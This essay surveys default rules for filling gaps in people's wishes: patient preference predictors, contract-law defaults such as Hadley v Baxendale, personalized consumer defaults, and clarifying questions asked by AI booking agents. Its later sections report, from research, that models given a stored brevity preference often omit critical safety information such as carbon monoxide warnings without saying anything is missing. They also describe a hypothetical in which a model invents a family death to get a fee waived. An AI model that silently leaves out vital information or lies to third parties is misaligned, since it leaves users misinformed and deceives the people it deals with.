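A single rating of how much a patient values survival can miss how that value changes with the condition. Suppose people on average rate the importance of survival at 8 out of 10 after a severe stroke and 4 in advanced dementia. Ruth, an invented patient, is a singer who dreads losing her speech, but she saw her mother enjoy company long into dementia, so she would rate it 5 after a stroke and 7 in dementia. Her ratings average 6, as do the population's, so a single rating would make her look typical. Like Ines the traveller, she has a *d(u)*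 of zero and deviates only through *i(u,c)*, so her answers about strokes would mislead a doctor about her wishes in dementia.

The case against fixed ratings doesn't show that many patients are like Ruth. Most people may shift in the same direction when the illness changes, as the respondents did when the invented patients had dementia. A population predictor can capture such a shift, because it belongs to *s(c)*. To find personal reactions, researchers would have to give many people the same dilemmas more than once.

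### Whether a good guess respects the patient

Some critics would reject a group-based predictor even if it predicted patients' wishes more accurately than any relative could. The philosopher Stephen John imagines Jane, an elderly and observant Catholic. Her age and religion may both help to predict her wishes, but she might accept her religion as a reason for choosing a treatment and resent a decision based on her age. John thinks that respecting her autonomy requires basing the decision on considerations she would endorse.

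The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compares the predictor to a lawsuit based only on statistics. Suppose one company owns 99% of a town's blue buses and a blue bus kills a man. Many legal scholars think a court shouldn't hold the company liable on that figure alone. The figure leaves out what this company did, much as demographic data leave out what this patient thought.

Defenders reply that a predictor treats age as evidence of what Jane wants, not as a reason why she should want it. They add that the lawsuit differs because a defendant starts with a presumption in its favour, whereas there may be no neutral option when neither the patient's wishes nor the best treatment is clear. Withholding treatment is as much a guess about the patient as giving it. Relatives also use group evidence when they reason that nobody Jane's age would want to live like that.

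I find this reply persuasive for patients who mainly care which treatment they get.

It is weaker for someone who had asked that such a tool not be used on her, and defenders accept that her request would count against using it.

Personalization addresses the complaint about the kind of evidence by using evidence of the patient's own values, which age and education do not provide. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 that cites an email from 1990, in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father was after a stroke. His family could read the email and decide how much it should count.

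Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, replies that if such an email exists, the family should read it. Training a model on it removes the date, the recipient and any sign that the writer was joking. If no such evidence exists, the model will still produce an answer, based on patterns in what other people have written. It might, for example, predict that a patient would refuse life support because people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse it. That prediction would be as group-based as Rid and Wendler's, but harder to recognise because it might be written in the patient's own style. Marchegiani prefers a search tool that finds the patient's relevant statements and shows them word for word, with their source and date, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment.

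This is a strong argument about explicit statements, but it works less well for weights, which people seldom state. Suppose a patient has refused three exhausting treatments and accepted two mild ones. A search tool could list all five decisions, but the family would still have to work out what they imply about a sixth treatment that is moderately exhausting and fairly likely to succeed. A statistical model might do that better, but it would also draw on patterns in other people's choices, as a mixed logit does when it estimates one traveller's weights from a few flight choices. Its estimate would rest on both the patient's own decisions and group data, so a critic who objects to any use of group data would have to object to this too.

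### A default that relatives can overrule

Shalowitz and colleagues considered using a prediction to inform relatives, to replace them, or to do whichever of the two the patient had chosen in advance. A compromise is a soft default, in which doctors follow the prediction unless the relatives object. Under a hard default, doctors would follow it even if the relatives object. In a survey that asked patients to suppose that a predictor improved accuracy, 54% wanted their families to receive the prediction, 18% preferred the soft default, 7% preferred the hard one, and 15% didn't want anyone to use the prediction.

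A soft default helps most if relatives can tell when the patient is an exception. The stroke study suggests that they often can't. Across its four questions, relatives departed from the majority's choice 143 times and were right 53 times (37%). If they had overruled a default every time they disagreed with it, accuracy would have fallen from 81% to 76.5%. But these relatives were guessing without seeing a prediction. A daughter who learns that 97% of patients want tPA would probably object only if she had a specific reason, such as a conversation she remembers. Doctors could ask for that reason without requiring her to prove it.

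Relatives might also hesitate to object when they should. Earp and colleagues want the tool to be optional and final responsibility to stay with relatives and doctors. A reviewer of their 2026 paper warned that families could feel obliged to use it anyway, and the authors agreed this was a risk. They recommend small, controlled trials to measure this pressure before hospitals adopt such tools widely.

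The right default also depends on which mistake is worse, whereas accuracy counts both kinds equally. Withholding resuscitation from someone who wanted it cannot be reversed, but if doctors resuscitate someone who didn't want it, they can sometimes withdraw treatment later, though the patient may have suffered in the meantime. That is a reason to require stronger evidence for withholding treatment than for giving it. Doctors already generally attempt resuscitation unless there is clear reason to think the patient was against it.

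## How contract law fills gaps in agreements

A court that finds a gap in a contract has to consider what two parties wanted, whereas doctors treating an unconscious patient try to reconstruct the wishes of one person. By the time of the trial, the parties usually want opposite things. Suppose a shop sells a television and neither the shop nor the buyer mentions delivery. If they later quarrel over who should transport it, the court has to supply a term that neither of them wrote. It can't avoid this by refusing to enforce incomplete contracts. As Craswell points out in *Contract Law* (1998), a refusal would itself be a default rule, and no real contract covers every possibility.

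The parties can opt out of a default by agreeing on something else. Legal scholars disagree about whose preferences a default should follow.

### The term most parties would have chosen

A majoritarian default is the term that most parties in the same position would have chosen if they had thought about it. Under American sales law, the buyer of a television collects it from the seller's place of business unless the contract states otherwise. This rule is a majoritarian default if most buyers and sellers prefer it.

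The usual justification is that such a default saves drafting costs. Suppose a clause replacing the default delivery term costs $20 to negotiate, and 800 of 1,000 pairs of buyers and sellers prefer collection while the rest prefer home delivery. If collection is the default, the other 200 pairs spend a total of $4,000 replacing it. If home delivery is the default, the 800 spend $16,000. Craswell gives a second reason, which applies to unlikely events. Hardly anyone will pay to write a clause about a flood that may never happen, so the court's default will stay in force, and the parties will get a good term only if that default is good.

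The default that most pairs want may not be the cheapest, because opting out can cost some pairs more than others. If the 200 pairs who want home delivery each had to spend $100 on a clause to opt out, a default of collection would cost $20,000, and home delivery would be the cheaper default even though most pairs don't want it. Lawyers call a default that suits only a minority a "minoritarian" default.

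### Hadley v Baxendale

In 1854 an English court decided a case about a Gloucester mill that had stopped because its crankshaft broke. The owners sent the shaft away by carrier as a pattern for a new one. The carrier delivered it late, the mill stood idle for several extra days, and the owners sued for their lost profits. The court ruled against them, limiting damages to losses that would naturally follow from a delay or that both sides could have had in mind when they made the contract.

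In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner used this rule to illustrate what they called a penalty default, a term that the better-informed party dislikes and so has to speak up to replace. A mill owner who wants cover for a large loss must tell the carrier about the risk, and the carrier can then take more care and charge for it.

Some invented figures show how this works. The table gives the cost of handling a parcel plus the average loss from delay.

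| | Customer who loses $100 by a delay | Customer who loses $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary care ($10, 10% arrive late) | $20 | $110 |
| Special care ($40, 1% arrive late) | $41 | $50 |

Only the second kind of parcel deserves special care. Suppose 90 of every 100 customers send the first kind, carriers compete until prices equal costs, and negotiating a special term costs $15. If carriers must compensate every loss in full but can't tell the customers apart, they will give all parcels ordinary care and charge everyone $29. A customer with $1,000 at stake is then fully covered at a low price, and so doesn't disclose the stakes. The other customers could negotiate a price of $20, but doing so would cost them $15 and save them only $9.

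If the default instead limits compensation to $100, customers who accept it pay $20. Customers with $1,000 at stake do better to negotiate for special care and full compensation, which costs them $65 including the negotiation, because accepting the default would cost them $110 on average. The total cost for 100 parcels falls from $2,900 to $2,450. If the proportions of the two groups were reversed, full compensation would be the better default, because only the few customers with little at stake would need to negotiate.

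In this example, the limit is also the term most customers want, which is close to an objection by the legal scholar Eric Posner. *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data* (Porat and Strahilevitz, 2014) reports his argument that contract law has no penalty defaults. A majoritarian default also makes people with unusual needs speak up, and fewer parties have to opt out. A clearer candidate for a penalty default is the American rule on missing quantities. If a sales contract doesn't state a quantity, the court treats it as zero, which can't be what either side intended.

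Customers may also keep quiet for reasons the example leaves out. For instance, a carrier with few competitors could respond to news of a large loss by raising its price by far more than its costs increase. In *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale* (1999), Adler objects that the theory treats the damage from a breach as certain, when it is a matter of chance. Real customers don't divide neatly into those who will lose $100 and those who will lose $1,000. In *Information and the Scope of Liability for Breach of Contract* (1991), Bebchuk and Shavell had already worked out when limited liability does better than unlimited liability and when it does worse.

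### What drafters would have to know

Schwartz and Scott (2016) argue in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project* that lawmakers can seldom learn enough to write good defaults for businesses. Suppose two-thirds of the firms in an industry prefer one rule for ending a contract, which is worth 100 to each pair of them. The remaining third prefer another rule, worth 220 to each pair. For every three pairs, the majority's rule produces 200 and the minority's 220, so the minority's rule is better overall. But if each minority pair also gets 50 from the majority's rule, that rule produces 250 and becomes the better one. Drafters would therefore need to know how many firms prefer each rule, what each rule is worth to them, how much they lose under the wrong rule and how much they would spend on opting out. The professors and lawyers who draft model laws rarely have such figures.

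Default rules would also need to vary by trade. A buyer of wheat, which is perishable, should report defects sooner than a buyer of machines, so no single deadline suits both. American drafters often responded with a standard, such as notice within a "reasonable" time. Schwartz and Scott think this gives businesses very little, because they could write "reasonable" themselves at almost no cost, and arguing in court about what it means is the expensive part. The defaults that have lasted tend to be formulas. If a seller fails to deliver, the buyer can claim the difference between the market price and the contract price, and a court can apply this to wheat or copper pipe if it knows the two prices.

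This argument combines two kinds of variation. The deadline for reporting defects varies mainly with the trade, so it belongs to *s(c)*, the shift everyone makes in a given situation. A national drafter can't know every trade, but a grain merchant knows what is usual for wheat. Other terms, such as the quantity, depend on the particular buyer and seller, so even a drafter who understood every industry couldn't supply them.

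Schwartz and Scott offer historical evidence that businesses opt out of defaults they dislike. Courts once made sellers liable for all damage that defective goods caused, but from the 1930s manufacturers routinely excluded part of that liability in their contracts. Opting out is a less reliable test of what consumers want, and Schwartz and Scott's argument doesn't cover them. Only about one American consumer in 200 opted out of a federal default that lets financial firms share customers' information, which is weak evidence that the rest liked it. Defaults can also outlast the contracting problems they solve, as Schwartz and Scott describe in *Obsolescence* (2021).

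Ayres replies that many existing rules do make parties reveal information. Schwartz and Scott answer that a party reveals something whenever it replaces a default, so the test should be whether the disclosure leads the other side to perform better. Other scholars would adjust how finely lawmakers tailor their rules. Geis (2006), in *An Experiment in the Optimal Precision of Contract Default Rules*, used data and modelling to compare simple defaults with customised ones, and found that a simpler rule can save more in transaction costs than a more accurate one.

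In *Autonomy Defaults in Contract Law*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Hanoch Dagan and Michael Heller reject majority preferences as the guide to defaults for most contracts, but accept them for well-advised firms that only want to make money. For jobs, marriages and homes, they think defaults should protect people's ability to direct their own lives, even if that is somewhat less efficient. A lawmaker who agrees has less need to measure what each group would pay for a term, but still has to decide which term protects people best.

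### Defaults made from a person's data

Porat and Strahilevitz accept that people differ and propose giving them different defaults. Their first example is inheritance. In studies they cite, 55% of married fathers left everything to their spouse, compared with 34% of married mothers. Courts could therefore divide property differently for men and women who die without a will.

Knowing a parent's sex would help the law only a little in choosing a default. Suppose it had to choose between leaving everything to the spouse and leaving something to others, and there were equal numbers of fathers and mothers. A single default of leaving something to others would match the wishes of 55.5% of them, and separate defaults for fathers and mothers would match those of 60.5%. These figures come from people who wrote wills. People who don't write wills tend to be poorer and to die younger, and may have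 different wishes.

Porat and Strahilevitz call a default based on one trait crude. They prefer granular defaults, which would combine many traits with past behaviour such as purchases, web searches and phone use. In their proposal, a million Americans, whom they call guinea pigs, would be paid and given full information and plenty of time to choose their terms. Everyone else would get the terms chosen by the guinea pigs most similar to them, and could inspect their own profile, ask for changes or opt out. The patient preference predictor has a similar purpose, but its designers would use surveys instead of observed behaviour.

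The simplest case in consumer contracts is a shopper in a wheelchair who buys a large television. Home delivery would be a better default for him than collection, and the shop can see why. In a more ambitious case, a tenant rents a flat at half the usual price and then finds plaster falling from a bedroom ceiling. Most American courts would treat the lease as including a promise that the flat is fit to live in. Porat and Strahilevitz suggest that a court might leave the promise out if the tenant's purchases show a habit of accepting lower quality to save money. The court would then be inferring a weight from past choices and using it to remove a protection. They present the link between shopping habits and housing preferences as a hypothesis to test, and concede that some protections may be important enough to apply to everyone who hasn't explicitly given them up.

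The evidence that such inferences would work is thin. One model predicted 33% of the variation in extraversion and 17% in conscientiousness from people's Facebook activity. But a court or firm would then have to infer a preferred term from personality. In a pilot survey of about 340 people, Strahilevitz and a colleague found that none of the five main personality traits significantly predicted whether someone was an organ donor. Social conservatism explained 9% of the variation, which Porat and Strahilevitz consider probably too little to justify different defaults. The digital twins had much the same trouble inferring a specific preference from a general record.

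### Who pays for a personal default

Personalized defaults also change who pays for whom. Porat and Strahilevitz imagine Dana, who researches every purchase, and Jim, who buys on impulse and often changes his mind. Suppose a returned television costs the shop $50, and Dana returns one purchase in 50 while Jim returns one in five. If both have a right to return and pay the same price, the shop must add $5.50 to each sale, so Dana pays $4.50 towards Jim's returns. If only Dana has the right, the shop adds 50 cents to each sale, and Jim pays 50 cents for a right he doesn't have. The subsidy disappears only if the price is personalized too. But the shop could then overcharge customers whose data show that they fear risk, and other people will find this hard to notice when every customer gets a different deal.

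People might also change their behaviour to get better terms. A Canadian credit card company found that customers who bought felt pads for their furniture were unusually likely to repay their debts. Once that became known, anyone about to apply for a mortgage had a reason to buy them. Porat and Strahilevitz expect little of this, partly because firms will keep their methods secret and partly because pretending to be someone else for years is expensive. But Porat and Strahilevitz also want to let people inspect and correct their profiles, which is hard to reconcile with the secrecy because customers can't do much with a profile without knowing which purchases affect it.

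They answer the stereotyping objection by arguing that every default relies on statistics about groups, and that more detailed data describe a person better. They still reject a default that would give a bride her husband's surname, although most American women who marry take it, because it would reinforce an unequal custom. They are more open to a default that draws on many traits, though those traits might still include race and sex.

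Privacy is a more direct obstacle. The scheme depends on tracking what people do, which strict data protection laws, such as Europe's, could prevent. Porat and Strahilevitz also doubt that judges could apply personal defaults well after a dispute has begun, so they would mostly leave the task to firms and agencies, which could set the terms before the customer signs.

### A survey of privacy terms

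Before personalizing a default, a lawmaker could check how much people differ about that term. Strahilevitz and Luguri (2019), in *Consumertarian Default Rules*, did this for privacy. They propose filling gaps in consumer contracts with what most consumers expect, regardless of what the company would have preferred. Consumers' expectations are easier to measure than a bargain between two sides, and the company, which wrote the contract, can write in a different term if it wants one.

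The survey covered 1,955 American adults, who matched the population on age, sex, race, education and region. Respondents were randomly assigned to answer questions about either what companies may or must do or what the rules ought to be. The table gives average answers on a scale from 1 (complete disagreement) to 7 (complete agreement).

| Statement | Is this the rule? | Should it be? |
|---|---|---|
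| Google may record where people go while they use its maps | 5.16 | 4.11 |
| Google may share people's locations with nearby shops for advertising | 4.13 | 2.70 |
| Amazon may combine smart speaker data with Fitbit's to identify runners | 3.88 | 2.40 |
| 23andMe may sell genetic data to drug companies for research | 3.38 | 2.08 |
| 23andMe must encrypt genetic data | 4.97 | 5.75 |

People came closest to agreeing that companies should encrypt genetic data and should not sell it. They split over whether Google should record their movements while they use its maps. The standard deviation for that question was 2.17, compared with 2 for an even spread over all seven answers, so no single default there would suit nearly everyone.

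Expectations and wishes can also conflict. Of the respondents asked what is allowed, 74% thought 23andMe may store customers' genetic information, but only 23% of those asked what should be allowed thought it should be allowed to. Strahilevitz and Luguri would accept a default based on either, as long as lawmakers choose one and apply it consistently. Expectations fit existing law better, but some are mistaken. For example, most respondents believed the law requires encryption, though no federal law broadly required it. Under the proposed default, a company that didn't encrypt such data would have to clearly tell its customers.

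Agreement also weakened when privacy cost extra. Respondents strongly opposed letting Amazon share speaker data with a music streaming service, with an average of 1.98. Yet only about 38% would pay more for a speaker that didn't share personal information with other companies. The average extra payment they named was between $58 and $79 on a device that cost about $150, though the amounts varied widely. Most people seem to support a ban on sharing only as long as it is free, so a ban that raised the price by $60 would make most buyers pay for something they had said they wouldn't buy.

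### Instructions to an agent

An agent, unlike a carrier, is supposed to act in the interest of the person giving the instructions. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) is an influential summary of American law. Under section 2.02, agents may do what the principal, the person they act for, has told them to do or implied, and whatever else is necessary to achieve the principal's objectives. What they may do depends on how they reasonably understand those instructions and objectives when deciding how to act.

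If an agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, that meaning governs, even if it goes against custom or hardly anyone else would use the words that way. If the agent doesn't know, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean in context, which includes custom.

Suppose most of a travel agent's clients mean the lowest fare when they ask for the cheapest flight, but one regular client has explained that she also counts the cost of a hotel if a connection strands her overnight. The agent has to include the hotel for her. For a stranger, the agent can assume the ordinary meaning unless something about the request suggests asking first. The mill owners in Gloucester couldn't make the carrier pay for a loss it had no reason to expect, but this agent knows about the hotel and so can't excuse a bad booking by pointing out that most clients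 care only about the fare.

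## A booking agent that can assume, infer or ask

A travel agent who doesn't know what a client means by "cheapest" can ask before booking. A court ruling on a broken contract is too late to ask, but it can adopt a penalty default that pushes the parties to future contracts to state what they want. An AI agent can start from the shared default, adjust it to fit the user's past choices, and ask about whatever is still unclear. But each question uses some of the time the user hoped to save by delegating the errand.

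Decision theorists have had a rule for this since the 1960s. The value of information is the expected improvement in a choice from learning something first, and an agent should ask a question only if that value exceeds the cost of asking. Suppose the agent has beliefs *b* about a traveller's weights *w*, and U(a, w) is what flight *a* is worth to someone with those weights. If the agent books immediately, the most it can expect to achieve is

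V(b) = max_a E[U(a, w)]

If it asks first, each possible answer *y* would change its beliefs to b_y, and it could then pick the best flight for those beliefs. The question is therefore worth

Σ P(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. If the agent would book the same flight after every answer, the question is worth nothing, however much it would reveal about the traveller.

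### What an answer is worth

If half of all travellers to Lisbon put .75 of their weight on price and the other half put .75 on time, a compromise flight gives everyone about 11% less than the best attainable utility. A correct answer about which group a traveller belongs to removes that loss. If everyone's weights lie between .4 and .6, a flight chosen with equal weights gives every traveller within 2% of the best attainable utility, so no answer can add more than that.

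The answer is most valuable when travellers are evenly split. If 90% belong to one group and the agent books for that group, asking would improve the result by only 4% on average. An agent that considers only this average may never ask, even though travellers in the minority lose far more.

To apply the rule, the agent has to measure the gain and the cost in the same units. In the evenly split population, the best single booking for everyone loses an average of $63, so the answer is worth $63. Replying takes perhaps ten seconds, which costs a traveller who values an hour at $90 about 25 cents. Weights between .4 and .6 correspond to $20 to $45 an hour, and if travellers are spread evenly over that range, the answer is worth about $3, which is still more than the cost of replying. On an errand with a tenth as much at stake, the answer would be worth 30 cents, and the agent should probably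 proceed without asking, because the 25 cents covers only the seconds spent typing and not the rest of the interruption.

### Agents that calculate before asking

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that follows this rule. A language model estimates how likely the user is to have each possible preference and proposes some questions. It simulates the answers to see how each would change its estimates and its choice. The agent asks the question with the highest value, and acts once no question is valuable enough to justify asking.

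In one test, the agent saw which of three flights a user had picked in each of five earlier rounds, then picked one of three new flights for the user. The flights differed on eight features, such as price, airline and number of stops. Other agents asked a fixed number of questions, or kept asking until the model's stated confidence in its choice reached a threshold. In the results for GPT-4.1 below, a higher score means the chosen flight suited the user better, and the last two columns subtract a penalty for the questions.

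| Method | Score | Questions | Net score at 0.01 per question | Net score at 0.05 per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Ask until 70% confident | 0.23 | 1.09 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Ask until 90% confident | 0.24 | 2.82 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Always ask two | 0.32 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Always ask four | 0.36 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Value of information, assuming a cost of 0.01 | 0.36 | 1.49 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
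| Value of information, assuming a cost of 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The agent that waited for 90% confidence asked nearly twice as many questions as the one in the second to last row and chose worse flights. Some of the difference probably comes from asking better questions as well as from stopping at the right time, since one and a half well-chosen questions helped as much as four asked by routine.

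The last row shows that when a question really cost 0.05, the agent did better if it assumed a cost of only 0.01. With accurate estimates the true cost should have worked best, so the model probably undervalued the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash seems to have overvalued answers in a guessing game, where the agent lost to simpler methods at the two highest question costs. At the highest, it also lost to an agent that never asked. An accurate calculation can't do worse than never asking, on average, because not asking is always one of its options.

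A confidence threshold also doesn't account for the stakes. The guessing game gave 1 point for identifying an animal and 10 for diagnosing a patient. In one example, an agent with a 90% threshold stopped after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information agent asked thirteen and got it right. With the animal, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions, 55% confident but correct, while the threshold agent asked seventeen.

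Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, tested a similar agent, REVOIR, on cooking tasks in a simulated home. It had no demonstrations to learn from, but it could ask about hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served before food. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the simulated users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions on this task, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six percentage points better than an agent that always asked. Asking less doesn't improve a plan by itself, so REVOIR must have asked better questions or used the answers better.

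REVOIR also benefited from examples of what other users wanted. It satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences with those examples and 49.5% without them, so a rough shared default was still useful to an agent that could ask questions.

Sometimes the easiest way for an agent to find out what a user wants is to act and let her correct the result. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct a wrong answer. REVOIR then asked fewer questions, and its combined total of questions and corrections also fell, while the totals for the other methods rose. Likewise, if a traveller can cancel a booking free of charge, an agent can book the flight she most likely wants and show it to her. It should be more inclined to ask first if the fare is non-refundable.

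### Answers that the agent can use again

A question that isn't worth asking for one booking may be worth asking for ten. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that carries a penalty of 0.15 and whose answer improves the result of each relevant task by 0.05. An agent that considers only the current task will never ask it, but over four relevant tasks the answer improves results by a total of 0.20, which is more than the penalty.

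They tested the idea on synthetic users with errands such as booking flights, reserving restaurants and arranging meetings. Over 20 errands, about a third of the preferences worth asking about were worth it only because the agent could reuse the answer. An agent that valued each question only for the current task learned 5% of these preferences, while one that also counted future tasks learned 80%. Counting future tasks improved the score only slightly. Among users who had such preferences, the score after costs rose from 13.46 to 13.73. Over ten errands and all users, it rose from 6.66 to 6.76, which could be chance.

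When Wang and colleagues removed the penalty for questions from the agent's calculation, it asked 1.79 times as many questions. The value of its choices rose by 0.07, but its score after penalties fell by 0.257. An agent that asked about everything it didn't know scored 4.92, compared with 6.29 for an agent that never asked. These results depend on the penalties the researchers chose, and real users may be more or less patient.

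Each synthetic user has one fixed profile for every errand, which also makes their answers easy to reuse. An answer about *d(u)*, a traveller's stable deviation from the default, would be reusable for the same reason. But if Ines says on holiday that her time is worth $35 an hour, an agent that reuses that figure before her next meeting will overestimate the value of her time by $10 an hour.

### Asking about the person or the trip

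The agent's question should depend on what it doesn't know. In *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?*, An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) consider a home assistant deciding whether to close the blinds. If its prediction rests mostly on what other people do, it should ask about the user's habits, such as whether they usually want the blinds closed when the afternoon sun reaches the desk. If it knows the user's habits but can't tell what is happening, it should ask about the current situation, such as whether the user is working on the screen.

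For the flight to Lisbon, an agent that doesn't know the traveller could ask, "Do you usually mind changing planes if it saves money?" One that knows her but not the trip could ask, "Do you have to be anywhere on the day you land?" The second question helps even with a stranger, because the agent can use the answer to choose which shared default to apply. To uncover Ines's pattern, the agent would have to ask about the person and the situation together, as in, "Do you mind long layovers when you travel for work?"

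An and colleagues also think an assistant should sometimes stop asking. If someone's choices keep varying after long observation, they may have no stable preference, and the assistant could rotate among acceptable options or pick the one that is easiest to undo. This proposal hasn't been tested in an experiment, and it would be hard to apply to someone like Ines. Her choices look random to an agent that doesn't record why she is travelling, so it would stop asking even though the reason for each trip would reveal a pattern.

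### Users who have no answer yet

Users often don't have an answer yet when an agent asks what they prefer. A first-time hiker can't say what tread depth she wants on her boots, because she doesn't know that it affects where she can walk safely. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) distinguish features that people can state a preference about straight away, features they need to see examples of, and features that somebody has to explain to them. They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, and every participant needed an example or an explanation for at least one. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

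CoShop, their benchmark, applies this to shopping for clothes, films and books. A simulated customer starts out aware of only a few preferences and discovers others when the agent asks about, shows or explains the relevant feature in the right way. After up to five turns of conversation, the agent recommends five items and the customer picks one. The pick counts as correct if it is the item a real person bought or rated highly. The best results were 56% for clothes, 46% for films and 20% for books.

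The agents had more trouble learning customers' preferences than searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to converse with these customers. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% with customers who could answer any question and 27.7% with those who needed examples or explanations for some features. No agent got customers to reveal more than 54% of their preferences. The agents hardly ever explained a technical feature, and GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm things customers had already made clear.

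Saracay and colleagues then replaced the agents' descriptions of items during the conversation with complete ones. The accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, rose from 36% to 46%, which supports their view that customers had learned too little. The simulation still simplifies how people form preferences. Its customers need only one suitable mention of a feature to form a preference about it, and they never change their minds. It also counts only one item as right, whereas a real shopper might be happy with several.

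*ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark with travel and shopping tasks, shows a similar weakness. Some preferences arise only when the agent mentions a feature, as when a traveller learns that one flight includes a meal and realises that she wants one. The best of five models satisfied all of a user's preferences in less than 30% of cases. On the shopping tasks, the models satisfied 71–84% of the preferences that users would reveal if asked, but only 9–30% of those that arose only when the agent mentioned a feature. On the travel tasks, preferences that no available option could meet were about as hard, because the agent had to say so and negotiate an alternative.

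Telling models to consider at each step whether a preference was unclear didn't reliably help. It made little difference to the stronger models, but Llama 3.1 70B asked so many questions that it completed only 22.5% of the travel tasks, down from 95.7%.

Asking is also less valuable when preferences are unsettled. If travellers in the evenly split population name the right group only 80% of the time, the agent can deliver about 93% of the best attainable utility on average, so the answer is worth 4% rather than 11%. Few people could say what an hour of their time is worth, so an agent would probably learn more by showing a traveller two real options, such as a $115 flight that takes 9.8 hours and a $305 flight that takes 3.5. The choice experiments on air travel used this method.

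### Preferences that the agent remembers too broadly

Once an agent has an answer, it may apply that answer in situations the user never meant it to cover. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested five models on 100 everyday decisions and changed only what the assistant remembered about the user. In one of these decisions, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. A good reply has to mention carbon monoxide, even if the user doesn't ask about it.

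When memory held nothing about the user's tastes, 4–16% of answers, depending on the model, left out at least one critical item. Adding "Prefers short, simple answers" to memory raised this to 12–64%. In 78–96% of these cases, the answer gave no sign that anything was missing. Lack of space doesn't fully explain the omissions, since Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the model with the highest rate, included a warning about the generator's distance from the house in a 23-word answer.

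A preference for short answers is a weight, and the user may really hold it. Wanting to be warned about a lethal gas is closer to an implicit limit that nearly everyone shares, and someone who once asked for shorter recipes still wants that warning. An agent that leaves it out for brevity applies the preference too broadly. A booking agent can make the same mistake if it remembers that a traveller likes cheap flights and books a 13-hour journey to a funeral.

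The models also applied the stored preference for short answers to trade-offs it had nothing to do with, such as time against money. In 20 of the decisions, the right choice depended on the user's own values, such as whether a parent should take the train or fly to Edinburgh with two young children. The models almost always set out the considerations on each side when the preference wasn't stored, but when it was, they picked an option without doing so in 3–38% of answers.

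Cahyono tried two remedies on a harder version, in which the assistant also remembered that the user was anxious and the user asked it to keep things simple. The first was an instruction never to leave out important information and to admit when details were missing. The models mostly admitted that details were missing instead of supplying them, and Gemini's rate of incomplete answers fell only from 68% to 58%. The second remedy had the model list what anyone in that situation must know, without looking at the user's profile, and then adapt the answer to the user. This worked better in four of the five models. A booking agent that keeps its defaults separate from its personal adjustments can do the same, by ruling out unacceptable flights before it applies what it remembers about the traveller.

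### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should handle gaps in a request. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its document, the Model Spec, around five values, the first being "Be faithful to human intent". According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), this means understanding what people want and value, and using judgement when that understanding is incomplete. For example, a model helping someone compare job offers may use a priority they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets them correct it.

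In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic similarly asks them to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its argument rewritten. Anthropic also asks Claude to respect standards that users leave unstated. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. The user can then decide what to do about them without having to answer a question first.

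OpenAI's examples show in more detail when a model should ask before acting. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has asked ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. If the user later requests a chocolate cake, the model should ask once and place the order if the user confirms. If the user requests cupcakes for their child's class, it should place the order without asking. A model that followed this example would avoid the kind of overreach Cahyono found, because it would consider the purpose of the standing instruction.

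For larger commitments, the model should agree on explicit limits with the user in advance. Before it books a business trip to London, it should propose, for example, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, then keep to them even if exceeding them would serve the user. Some limits apply without any agreement. For example, if a user tells the model to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, and the airline waives it only for bereaved passengers, the model may not invent a death in the family. It should report that it failed and ask whether the user will pay the fee.

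An earlier version of the Model Spec came closer to stating the value-of-information rule. OpenAI (2025) told models to consider "which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask questions as appropriate. That covers the benefit of an answer, but only the word "appropriate" accounts for the burden of asking. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the new version tells the model to check when the user might not endorse a request on reflection, or when an opportunity the user might want has come up.

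thezvi complains that many of the new examples have answers that several principles already settle, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The invented death fits that description, since hardly anyone would approve of it. A harder example for a booking agent would be a stranger who asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon when a fare $60 higher would save two hours. The model could book the cheaper flight, mention the faster one or ask first, and the best choice would depend on how widely travellers differ, whether the ticket is refundable and how much this user minds being asked.
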